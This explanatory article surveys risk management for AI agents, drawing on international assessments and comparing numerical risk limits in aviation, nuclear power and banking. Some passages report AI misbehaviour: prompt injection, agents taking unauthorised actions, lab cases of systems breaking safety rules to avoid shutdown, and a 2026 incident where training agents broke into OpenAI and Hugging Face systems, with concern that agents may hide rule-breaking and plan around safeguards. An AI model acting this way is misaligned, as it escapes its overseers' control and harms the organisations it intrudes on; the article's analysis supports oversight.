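# Risk management for AI agents, and how it compares with aviation, nuclear power and finance

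## What AI agents are, and what managing their risks involves

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems, with limited human review of each step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, do research and operate ordinary office programs. Risk management is the repeated cycle of identifying, analysing, reducing and governing risks. Aviation, nuclear power and finance have practised it for decades, under rules that outside authorities enforce. Risk management for agents is a few years old at most, and the international assessments of 2025 and 2026 describe it as immature. It is unclear how much of the older fields' practice applies to software that plans its own steps.

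### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot responds to a question or instruction with text, and a person decides what to do with it. In a company's accounts office, for example, a chatbot can explain how to match an invoice to a purchase order or draft a query to a supplier, but an employee still opens the attachments, updates the ledger and pays the supplier.

Now suppose the company installs an office assistant that can read email, edit files and make payments. The employee types a single instruction, "Deal with this week's invoices." The assistant searches the inbox, opens each attachment, looks up the matching order, edits the ledger, submits the payment and files the message. That might take thirty steps, and the employee may see only a short summary at the end.

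Both products can run on the same language model. They differ mostly in the surrounding software, which developers call scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model the goal and a list of available tools. The model returns text. If the text includes a request to use a tool, such as one that opens an attachment, the scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the software reaches a preset limit.

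Published definitions agree fairly closely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that adaptively performs complex tasks, uses tools and interacts with its environment "with little to no human oversight". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) uses nearly the same words. Its companion report on agents adds four capabilities from an International Telecommunication Union standard: perception, planning, memory and execution. In the office assistant, perception is reading the inbox, planning is breaking the instruction into steps, memory is the record of which suppliers it has already paid, and execution is the bank transfer.

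There is no sharp boundary between agents and other AI systems. A chatbot that searches the web is using a tool, and an assistant that stops for approval before every payment is less of an agent than one that pays anything under £5,000 unprompted. Risk depends less on whether a system is called an agent than on how much it can do before a person checks.

### Why acting changes the risk

When a system only produces text, a person decides whether to act on it. If a chatbot misreads an account number, somebody may notice the error before any money moves, whereas the same mistake by the office assistant sends the money to the wrong account. Bengio and colleagues treat agents as a heightened risk mainly because people have fewer chances to intervene before a failure does harm. Human review of a system's text is an imperfect check, since people tend to trust confident-sounding output, but it requires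 no extra work. Losing that check matters more when the action can't be undone. The office can restore a damaged ledger from a backup, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster or a salary file that the assistant has emailed to a stranger.

Reading email also creates risk, because anyone who knows the office's address can put text in front of the model, including text written to look like an instruction from the boss. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for hiding instructions in material an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. A chatbot that sees only what its user types gives outsiders much less opportunity to do this.

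Errors also compound over many steps. If the assistant gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the job, it has about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of completing thirty steps correctly and about a 37% chance of completing a hundred. These figures are only a rough guide, because agents sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes, which improves the odds, but an early mistake can also make later ones more likely. For example, if the assistant enters a supplier's name wrongly in the ledger at step four, the model may rely on that name at step twenty.

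The problem grows when agents hand work to other agents. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a literature review in which a lead agent divides the question among several subagents, so an error in one place can spread to the rest. Casper and Mindermann cite early evidence of agents carrying out unauthorised actions for people who were not their owners, and of unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another.

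Running many copies of one model also creates a risk, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes, whereas ten thousand human clerks make somewhat different ones. If ten thousand offices run an assistant on one model, a forged invoice that fools one copy will probably fool most of them, and on the same afternoon. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several supposedly independent protections at once. It also weakens the safeguard of having a second agent check the first, because a checker that runs on the same model may share the blind spot. A checker from another supplier helps less than one might hope, because separately developed models can come to process information in similar ways. Bengio and colleagues caution that evidence of such correlated failures in deployed multi-agent systems was still limited when they wrote. An advantage of uniformity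 is that one correction can reach every copy.

### The model, the agent and the organisation that deploys it

A model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A system combines one or more models with other components. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. An agent is a system made up of a model, scaffolding, tools, stored memory and permissions. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use.

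Four companies might be involved in the office assistant. One trains the model, a software firm builds the assistant around it, a third company deploys it in its accounts office, and a cloud provider rents out the machines it runs on. Sometimes one company fills several of these roles, as when a model developer sells its own agent.

The distinction matters because an agent's risk depends on what it can access as well as on its model. The same model poses very different risks in an assistant that can only read email and in one with access to the bank account. A test of the model alone therefore leaves out much of what determines the size of a loss. Casper and Mindermann make the related point that evaluation results may depend substantially on the tools, memory and set-up around the model.

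It matters for responsibility as well. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus divides the work of limiting an agent's access among the parties:

- The agent's developer limits permissions to the current task and builds in checks that run before each use of a tool.
- The deployer adapts those limits to its own setting and decides which actions need fresh authorisation.
- The cloud platform supplies isolated environments in which the agent can run.

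Each party lacks some control or information that another has. The employer can cap payments at £5,000 but cannot retrain the model. The model's developer can, but may not know that a particular customer has connected it to a bank account.

### The four parts of risk management

Standards for risk management use different terms, but Bengio and colleagues find that most have four connected parts: identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance. They define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm.

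Identification means finding, recognising and describing what could go wrong. A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm. For the office assistant, a first list of hazards might include a forged invoice, an overwritten ledger and a confidential file sent to the wrong person. Developers commonly use threat modelling, a structured way of mapping how harm could occur. They also use taxonomies of known risks, and some pay outsiders to report flaws.

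Analysis and evaluation mean working out how large each risk is and comparing it with a criterion. Suppose the assistant makes 20,000 payments a year, tests suggest that one in 5,000 goes astray, and the average loss is £3,000. The expected result is four stray payments a year, costing £12,000 in total. The employer then has to decide whether that is tolerable, which test results cannot determine. The average may also mislead if the account holds £2 million and nothing prevents a single transfer of that size, because that rare loss matters more than a typical one.

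In mitigation, the organisation chooses and applies controls. The employer could cap the size of payments, require a person to approve any new payee, or give the assistant read-only access to the payroll folder. Since each control can fail, Bengio and colleagues favour several independent layers, an approach called defence in depth. Some risk will remain, and somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable.

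Governance connects the other parts of risk management to how an organisation runs. It settles who answers for the assistant's payments, who may switch it off, what records the office keeps, and whom an employee tells when something looks wrong. Bengio and colleagues place governance at the centre of their diagram of the cycle because the other parts depend on it. For example, an approval rule does little good if nobody is responsible for checking that people follow it.

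The cycle repeats because the system and its surroundings change. The list of hazards needs another look when the employer connects the assistant to the company calendar, or when the developer updates the underlying model, even if the employer has changed nothing. Repetition matters more for agents than for most software. Casper and Mindermann organise their companion report by stage (design and development, testing and deployment, operation and monitoring), but they warn that agents blur the boundaries between these stages, since tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour in operation.

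### What makes a field mature

Systems in what Bengio and colleagues call "mature safety-critical industries" often have to meet quantifiable reliability thresholds. Other marks of maturity are long records of past failures, written standards, and authorities that can refuse or withdraw permission to operate. Aviation, nuclear power and finance have all four, in different proportions.

Aviation accident investigators have worked under common international rules since 1951. Under written certification standards, airliner manufacturers must show that any given catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which conventionally means a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. Authorities must certify an airliner before it enters service and can ground it afterwards, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people.

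Nuclear power has had few severe accidents, so its safety record consists largely of lesser events. Plant operators must report these events to their regulators, and countries share the reports through an international system. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes safety standards, and many regulators use numerical benchmarks for how often a reactor core may suffer damage. A plant needs a licence to run. In 1987 the US regulator ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty.

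Finance fits the pattern less closely. It has long records of bank failures (the US deposit insurer's go back to 1934), and the Basel Committee, a body of central banks and supervisors, writes standards that national authorities turn into rules. Supervisors can refuse or withdraw a bank's licence. But the main numerical standards set how much capital a bank must hold against losses, whereas those in aviation and nuclear power limit how often accidents may happen. The 2008 crisis also came after two decades of Basel standards. Even a mature field, with settled ways of measuring risk and acting on the measurements, may still measure the wrong things.

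### Who writes the assessments

Three bodies have produced the main international assessments that bear on agents, and none of them can bind a company or a government.

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared review of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first edition appeared in January 2025, but the field moved too fast for a yearly publication, so shorter updates began to appear between editions. The first key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition followed in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries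 and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, but the writing team had full discretion over the content. The report reviews research and makes no policy recommendations. Its evidence stops before December 2025, so it does not cover what agents did in 2026.

The *Singapore Consensus* came out of a meeting that Singapore's government convened on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. They included academics, officials and employees of AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, all contributing as individuals. The July 2026 document sets priorities for technical safety research, while its companion report collects emerging practices for managing agents. The companion report draws partly on developers' own publications, which are better evidence of what companies say they do than of how well it works. Casper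 and Mindermann themselves call its findings exploratory.

The United Nations General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General recommended its 40 members and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, according to the United Nations. Bengio co-chairs this panel as well, with the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines. The panel's mandate covers non-military AI, and its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel says its findings do not need UN approval.

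The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, in time for an intergovernmental meeting on AI governance in Geneva the following week. The report covers seven domains, including economics, child safety and the management of AI. The panel's thematic brief of 21 September 2026, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is much narrower. It examines an incident between May and July in which agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel drew on both companies' disclosures, an investigation by the outside evaluator METR, and wider research.

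Several people worked on more than one of these documents. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, lead writers of the Singapore document, also worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the companion report cites that report on why agents are riskier than other AI systems. Agreement among the assessments is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups would be.

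## What the international assessments say about agent risk management

All three groups of assessors consider risk management for agents immature, and their wording has barely changed. In January 2025 the first *International AI Safety Report* described approaches to managing agents' risks as only beginning to be developed. Eighteen months later, Casper and Mindermann wrote that "governance mechanisms for agentic systems are only just beginning to emerge". Agents improved considerably in between. Bengio and colleagues report that, in about a year, the length of programming tasks an agent could reliably complete rose from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour.

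Some of the assessments' conclusions cover more than agents. When Bengio and colleagues write of the "early stage of the general-purpose AI risk management ecosystem", they also mean chatbots and image generators. A practice can be fairly well established for chatbots and still be of little use for agents. For example, a filter that scans a chatbot's answers for bomb-making instructions can't detect that the office assistant is paying the wrong supplier.

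"Immature" can also mean at least four different things:

- Nobody can measure well how often an agent will fail, or how badly.
- Organisations have no common standard for what to measure or what result is good enough.
- There is little evidence that protective measures work in real use.
- Nobody makes an organisation do the work, or penalises it for doing the work badly.

These problems can exist separately, and they need different remedies. For example, a regulator can enforce a test that measures nothing useful, or a good test can go unused because no rule requires it. Bengio and colleagues supply most of the evidence on measurement and on whether protections work. Casper and Mindermann deal mainly with the lack of shared practice, and the UN panel criticizes the lack of outside control most directly.

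### Poor measurement

Bengio and colleagues write that "systematic evaluations of the reliability of AI agents are limited and lack standardisation", and they call research into metrics for AI's capabilities and effects "immature and fragmented". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) similarly concludes in its *Preliminary Report* that testers lack well-developed methods that account for how independently an agent can act, what it can affect, and what behaviour emerges once it is running.

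Many tests don't measure what their designers claim. A model may reach the right answer on a multiple-choice exam by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Test scores are also a poor guide to how models perform in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as the original models.

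Agents pose an added difficulty because their surroundings can change during a task. For example, a pop-up advertisement on a website can cause the whole task to fail. Even when an agent succeeds, its work may be less useful than it appears. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, an agent wrote code that worked, but people had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

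One of the better measures of agents' ability is the length of task they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In the 2025 evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, the most capable systems succeeded half the time on software tasks of just over two hours, but reached 80% success only on tasks of 25 minutes. That fairly modest gain in reliability required tasks about four-fifths shorter. Agents have improved since. An accounts office would want far better than 80%, and would also want to know what happens when an agent fails. A success rate doesn't show this, because it counts an agent that stops and asks for help the same as one that deletes the ledger.

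The contrast with older industries is sharpest in how much assurance engineers can give. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists "cannot yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour or complete its tasks correctly. One reason is that researchers often can't trace how an input leads to an output, because a model spreads information across billions or trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers studied the reliability of earlier software agents, but it is unclear how much of that work applies to agents built on language models.

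The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states, "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Engineers can't guarantee that an airliner won't crash either, but its manufacturer can estimate the probability and support the estimate with evidence. The lack of a guarantee is more serious for agents because there is no trustworthy estimate of the risk. The panel also reports growing evidence that agents already violate instructions, including laboratory cases in which AI systems broke safety rules to avoid being shut down.

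### No common standard

Developers of the most capable models publish frontier safety frameworks, which are plans for assessing and limiting severe risks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Similar terms have different meanings across the frameworks. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, a "high" rating at OpenAI meant that a model needed security controls and safeguards. At Microsoft it meant further review and mitigation, and at Meta it meant that the company would not release the model. Bengio and colleagues also find that the frameworks do not fully align with international standards for risk management.

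The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that jurisdictions use no unified mechanism for risk management and have no comparable evaluation standards. Some developers have begun to hold back models that exceed their internal risk thresholds, but each developer sets its own thresholds, "without standardized evaluation or external verification".

Agents have some common technical standards. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol specifies how an agent connects to tools and data, and Google has published protocols for agents to communicate with one another and to make payments. These standards mostly help agents connect, which developers have an obvious commercial reason to agree on, since an agent that works with everyone's tools is worth more. They probably have a weaker commercial reason to agree on a safety test that their own product might fail. Public bodies have started to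 work on testing. Bengio and colleagues mention new evaluations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology of how easily an attacker can hijack an agent, capability indicators from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and a toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute for testing agents in isolation.

The companion report to the Singapore Consensus comes closest to a shared list of what managing an agent involves. Casper and Mindermann set out ten principles, arranged by stage:

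| Stage | Principle | Meaning in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | The agent gets only the access its present task needs |
| | Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted |
| | Auditability | Records allow someone to check what it did |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Evidence supports putting it into use |
| | Adversarial resilience | It withstands deliberate attack |
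| | Multi-agent stability | Groups of agents behave safely together |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Software checks its actions as it runs |
| | Interruptibility | People can stop it |
| | Legibility | People can understand what it is doing |
| | Human oversight | People supervise it and can intervene |

They write that the practices and evidence behind the ten principles "vary considerably in maturity". Some principles are better established and easier to put into practice, with tools that work across different companies' products. Work on multi-agent systems and agentic supply chains (the models, tools and other components that an agent's developer takes from elsewhere) is less mature, and both remain areas of research.

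This unevenness is unsurprising. Least privilege has been a rule of computer security since the 1970s, and an organisation that already controls which employees can open the payroll folder can apply much of the same access control to an agent. Until recently, nobody had much reason to study how large groups of language-model agents behave together.

Principles such as legibility still need standards that specify, in this case, how much a person must be able to see. Until then, two companies could both endorse legibility while one keeps a full record of every tool call and the other offers a three-line summary, and an auditor could not say that either had broken a rule.

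### Little evidence that protections work

Bengio and colleagues conclude that protective measures fall short. Despite a great deal of research, they write, "no combination of methods ensures the high reliability required in critical domains". Better training and access to tools make failures less frequent but usually don't eliminate them. Deliberate attacks are a harder test. One initiative that invited the public to attack leading models gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks, each of which made a model break its developer's rules.

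The other conclusion is that evidence on how well the measures work in practice is limited, partly because organisations report few incidents and do little systematic monitoring. A company can therefore have a detailed safety framework without anyone being able to say how many accidents it has prevented. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI raises the same problem in governance more broadly, where dozens of instruments for building ethics and human rights into AI systems are in use but their effects are rarely measured.

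The usual answer to imperfect protections is to layer them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing can together cut the risk substantially although none is fully effective. The reasoning is sound, but it is hard to tell how much protection a second or third layer adds for an AI agent. Researchers have studied the effect of vaccines and masks for decades, while comparable figures for agent safeguards are scarce, as are figures on how often several safeguards fail together.

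Casper and Mindermann lean towards blaming many of the AI incidents so far on a lack of effort rather than a lack of knowledge. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. On this view, the urgent task is to get developers to routinely use the methods that the most careful developers already know.

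In its brief on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts that the immediate lesson is about basic cybersecurity practices that people overlooked. It considers it a graver problem that the way developers now train agents can leave them with goals that nobody gave them, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and hide it. If so, safeguards that work today may stop working once agents can understand them and plan around them. The panel says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

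These positions are compatible. An organisation that gives an agent too much access should reduce that access whatever the agent's goals are, and doing so requires no new science. If the main problem is neglect, rules and penalties could improve matters within a few years. But if agents are learning to work around their safeguards, a company could adopt every current practice and still be at risk. The evidence for neglect is currently stronger, since missing precautions are easy to identify after an incident, whereas an agent's goals have to be inferred from its behaviour.

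The panel's headline finding, that safeguards are "not advancing at the pace of capabilities", repeats the central warning that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI attached to its July report. This is a plausible expert judgement, but nobody has shown it with numbers because progress in safeguards is poorly measured. Progress in capabilities can be tracked with familiar benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning on which the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Safeguards have no equivalent measure, though there are some signs of progress. Bengio and colleagues note that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they did, although the rate is still relatively high.

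### Little enforcement

Most risk management for AI remains voluntary. Developers generally decide for themselves whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues write that "no established mechanism currently exists" for validating such decisions before release. There are no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks. One study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

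Companies also have weak incentives to manage these risks. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. It is therefore risky to rely on the better companies to set an example. Casper and Mindermann likewise call for stronger accountability, though their subject is mostly technical.

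According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the companies that build AI systems also design most of the safety tests for them, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Without the kind of rigorous third-party assessment that pharmaceuticals and aeronautics have, the panel writes, assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

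The European Union's AI Act and a 2025 California statute, SB 53, require developers to disclose certain safety information, and South Korea has passed requirements for "high-impact" AI systems in critical sectors. Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to judge what these rules would achieve. None of them was written mainly for agents, and a disclosure requirement is a modest kind of enforcement because it only obliges a company to publish what it does, even if it does little.

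### What organisations disclose about their agents

The assessments mostly describe the field from outside, but a newer source, a reporting framework hosted by the OECD, collects organisations' own accounts. Organisations use it to describe how they apply the voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 countries launched through the Hiroshima AI Process. The second version of the framework includes direct questions about agents, and *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) analyses the first responses on the subject.

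Of 31 reporting organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Their activities range from a handful of internal research agents to agentic features in thousands of product releases. The numbers fall as the questions get more demanding:

| What the 26 organisations report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specific practices to identify risks from agents | 20 | 77% |
| How they address agents in risk management over the life cycle | 16 | 62% |
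| Risk assessment of the whole system as well as the model | 8 | 31% |

The last row is the most revealing because so much of an agent's risk lies outside its model. Even small firms can look beyond the model. Russo and Choi quote a micro-enterprise that checks which tools and connections each AI product can reach and "what it could do without human action".

These figures probably make the field look better than it is. Organisations volunteer to take part, and those with good practices to report are more likely to do so. They also describe their own practices, which doesn't show that the practices work. There is some error in the other direction, because an organisation may assess whole systems without mentioning it. Still, companies that don't report at all seem unlikely to be doing better than those that do.

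The framework helps most with the lack of a common standard, because everyone answers the same questions. It helps much less with measurement or enforcement. Russo and Choi's conclusions are their own and not official OECD positions.

The AI Agent Index collects what developers make public about particular products. Its first edition surveyed 67 deployed agents in December 2024, and Bengio and colleagues cite it to support their conclusion that reliability testing is limited and unstandardised. The 2025 edition, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents in more detail. Developers had disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and there was no public information about testing by outsiders for 23.

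The index and the OECD framework cover different samples, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, most organisations in the OECD exercise can name something they do to identify risks from agents, while few developers in the index publish the results of such work. Reporting a process is much easier than reporting a result, but customers need the results to choose an agent. Companies sometimes have legitimate reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker, and outsiders can't tell whether a developer that publishes no results has tested its agent well or not at all.

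### The limits of the assessments

The international assessments all synthesise existing evidence, so they have the same gaps as that evidence. If a developer tests its agents thoroughly but publishes nothing, the testing won't appear in a literature review. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know especially little about the AI systems that companies use internally, which may be more capable than any on sale.

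The assessments also don't tell anyone what to do, which helps governments with different politics accept the same findings but limits the assessments' practical use. Bengio and colleagues list 37 methods of risk management, from bug bounties to whistleblower protection, in alphabetical order within each stage, and note that not all will suit every organisation. A company that can afford only five would need other guidance to choose them. The ten Singapore principles are more selective, but they list goals and don't rank methods.

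Consensus also has a drawback, because where experts disagree, the wording that most of them can accept may be vaguer than any one of them would have chosen. Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI affirm broad agreement with its *Preliminary Report*, but none has to endorse every point. The panel's September brief has a different weakness, because the panel released it as an advance unedited version only a couple of months after the events it examines.

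The February 2026 report has become outdated fastest, mainly because it now understates what agents can do. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that reliable automation of long or complex tasks "remains infeasible". In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading agents could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times as long in a year.

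Its treatment of loss of control is also dated, though less straightforwardly. Bengio and colleagues identified three conditions for such a scenario: an AI system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. They thought the systems of the time lacked the capabilities. In September, Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had all come together that summer in a real system rather than a laboratory.

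The definitions of loss of control differ, however. Bengio and colleagues use the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses it much more broadly, for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The 2026 incident does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition, because people did halt the agents.

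The February conclusions about risk management have held up better than those about capability. The Singapore and UN documents of July repeat most of the conclusions about risk management and cite more recent evidence. By December, fewer than a third of the organisations in the OECD exercise that used agents reported assessing the whole system.

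## Setting a tolerable level of risk

Somebody has to decide whether four stray payments a year from the office assistant are too many. Public authorities have largely decided how much risk is tolerable for airliners, reactors and banks, and have expressed those limits in numbers. AI developers have instead mostly based their limits on what a model can do.

### Aviation: one in a billion per flight hour

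The binding US rule that catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable" also requires that no single failure can cause one. The figure of one in a billion comes from guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), in which the Federal Aviation Administration advises manufacturers on how to show that they comply. The FAA pairs each level of severity with a maximum average probability:

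| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort, slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries, significantly smaller margins | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

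The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that failures of the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that such failures should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total proved impractical, so they assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total, or one per billion flight hours. These assumptions were rough, but the FAA keeps the result because airliners designed to it and to the rest of the guidance have proved acceptably safe in service.

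The FAA won't certify a design unless the manufacturer can show that it complies. In the two most severe categories, a calculated probability up to three times the limit can still pass. But the FAA doesn't accept the number alone. If experience shows that a failure can happen, the manufacturer can't rely on a calculation that it almost never will. The figures are also not targets for the accident rate.

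The FAA also applies these figures only to "statistically controllable" hazards, such as a component that fails at a known rate. It considers the probability of errors by pilots or mechanics infeasible to calculate. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts development assurance, a disciplined process of writing requirements and checking that the design meets them, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. An agent's mistakes look more like software flaws or pilots' misjudgements than like a valve wearing out, so even aviation regulators would probably not try to hold an agent to one in a billion by calculation alone.

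### Nuclear power: goals that are not licensing limits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had drafted a trial set in 1980. As the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) recounts, the commissioners started from the principle that a plant should add no significant risk to the lives of people nearby, and then gave that principle two numbers:

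- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance for new kinds of reactor, which the NRC has endorsed with clarifications, translates these into annual risks of about one in 2 million for early death and one in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

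Such goals are hard to apply to a particular plant, because the calculation has to run from a broken pump to the health of people living downwind. The NRC therefore uses two subsidiary targets for the plant itself. Per reactor-year, the frequency of core damage should be below one in 10,000, and the frequency of a large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate, should be below one in 100,000.

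A plant doesn't lose its licence for exceeding these figures, because the commissioners decided in 1990 that the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Plants must comply with the ordinary regulations whatever their estimated risk. The NRC uses the figures when an operator asks to change a plant's licensed design or operation. If the plant already exceeds one of them, the NRC expects the change to reduce that frequency or leave it unchanged. The figures also help the NRC decide whether to order an improvement. A change that cuts the frequency of core damage by at least one in 10,000 a year clearly counts as a substantial gain in safety, but the NRC must still find that the gain justifies the cost.

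The NRC's 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define a large release. The staff worked on a definition until 1993, when they concluded that any version would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to serve, and the commissioners let them stop. Anyone who proposes a maximum frequency for AI catastrophes will face the same problem, because the limit will mean little until people agree on what counts as a catastrophe.

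The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now also lets applicants for reactor licences propose their own risk metrics and performance objectives under a new route, Part 53, as Mondaq's legal commentary *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* explains. The route is optional and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. An applicant proposing its own metrics looks a little like an AI developer writing its own safety framework, but the NRC has to accept the applicant's case before it grants a licence.

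### Banking: capital for all but the worst year in a thousand

The main risk limit in banking is on how often losses may exhaust a bank's capital, the money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer. The Basel Committee designed its formula so that capital would cover a year's unexpected losses with 99.9% probability, as it explained in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). If the estimate were right, a bank's losses would exceed its capital about once in a thousand years.

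The formula applies to banks whose supervisors let them use their own estimates of risk. Under the rules published by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee), the inputs include the probability that a borrower defaults, the share of the loan the bank would then lose, and the amount outstanding. Suppose a bank has lent £1 billion, expects 1% of it to default in a year, and would lose 40% of each defaulted loan. The rules treat its expected loss of £4 million separately. The capital requirement is for the much larger loss in a year when many borrowers default together.

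Basel II's 99.9% target was the probability that a bank's required capital would cover its losses in a given year, or about one failure in a thousand years. But only a quarter to a half of that capital had to be of a kind that could absorb losses. *99.9% – really?* estimates that, for a bank with loans of average quality, the loss-absorbing part was sufficient with a probability of only 95% to 99%. At 95%, a bank would fail about once in twenty years, so it could meet every requirement while running perhaps fifty times the risk the target implied.

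Under the later Basel III rules, a bank that uses up part of its capital buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses. A 1991 US law requires regulators to tighten restrictions on a bank as its capital falls, and generally to close it within 90 days once its tangible equity drops to 2% of its assets.

A bank's board also approves a risk appetite, a statement of how much risk of each kind the bank will take. It might cap lending to property developers or the amount the bank could lose in a bad quarter. The board sets these limits within what regulators allow, and a breach normally goes to senior managers or the board, who must reduce the exposure or openly accept it. This is the closest equivalent to the employer's decision about the office assistant. The employer could write a similar statement on one page, with a maximum annual loss, a maximum single payment, and the name of the person who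 must act when the assistant exceeds either.

### What AI developers use instead

The most common limit in frontier AI safety frameworks is a capability threshold, a level of ability in a model that triggers stronger safeguards (*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The practical reason, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), is that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. A developer can test whether a model finds security flaws in software, but to estimate the risk, the developer would also need to know how many people will try to misuse the model, how often its safeguards will fail and how much damage will follow.

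Developers attach actions to these thresholds through if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer that adds security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if its model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One advantage is that the developer chooses its response before it has a finished product that it is eager to sell.

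It is often hard to tell whether the "if" condition has been met. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. They applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. This is a sensible way to treat an uncertain result, and it lets a developer act without first estimating a probability.

Most frameworks sort capabilities or risks into tiers, with stronger safeguards at each higher tier. Bengio and colleagues compared the frameworks that developers had published by the end of 2025. Four of them are below, with their thresholds grouped by whether they mainly concern people misusing a model or AI systems acting on their own. Developers revise these documents often, so they may have changed since then.

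| Framework | Mainly misuse | Mainly autonomous AI | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity | AI self-improvement | High: safeguards required. Critical: halt development until safeguards meet a set standard |
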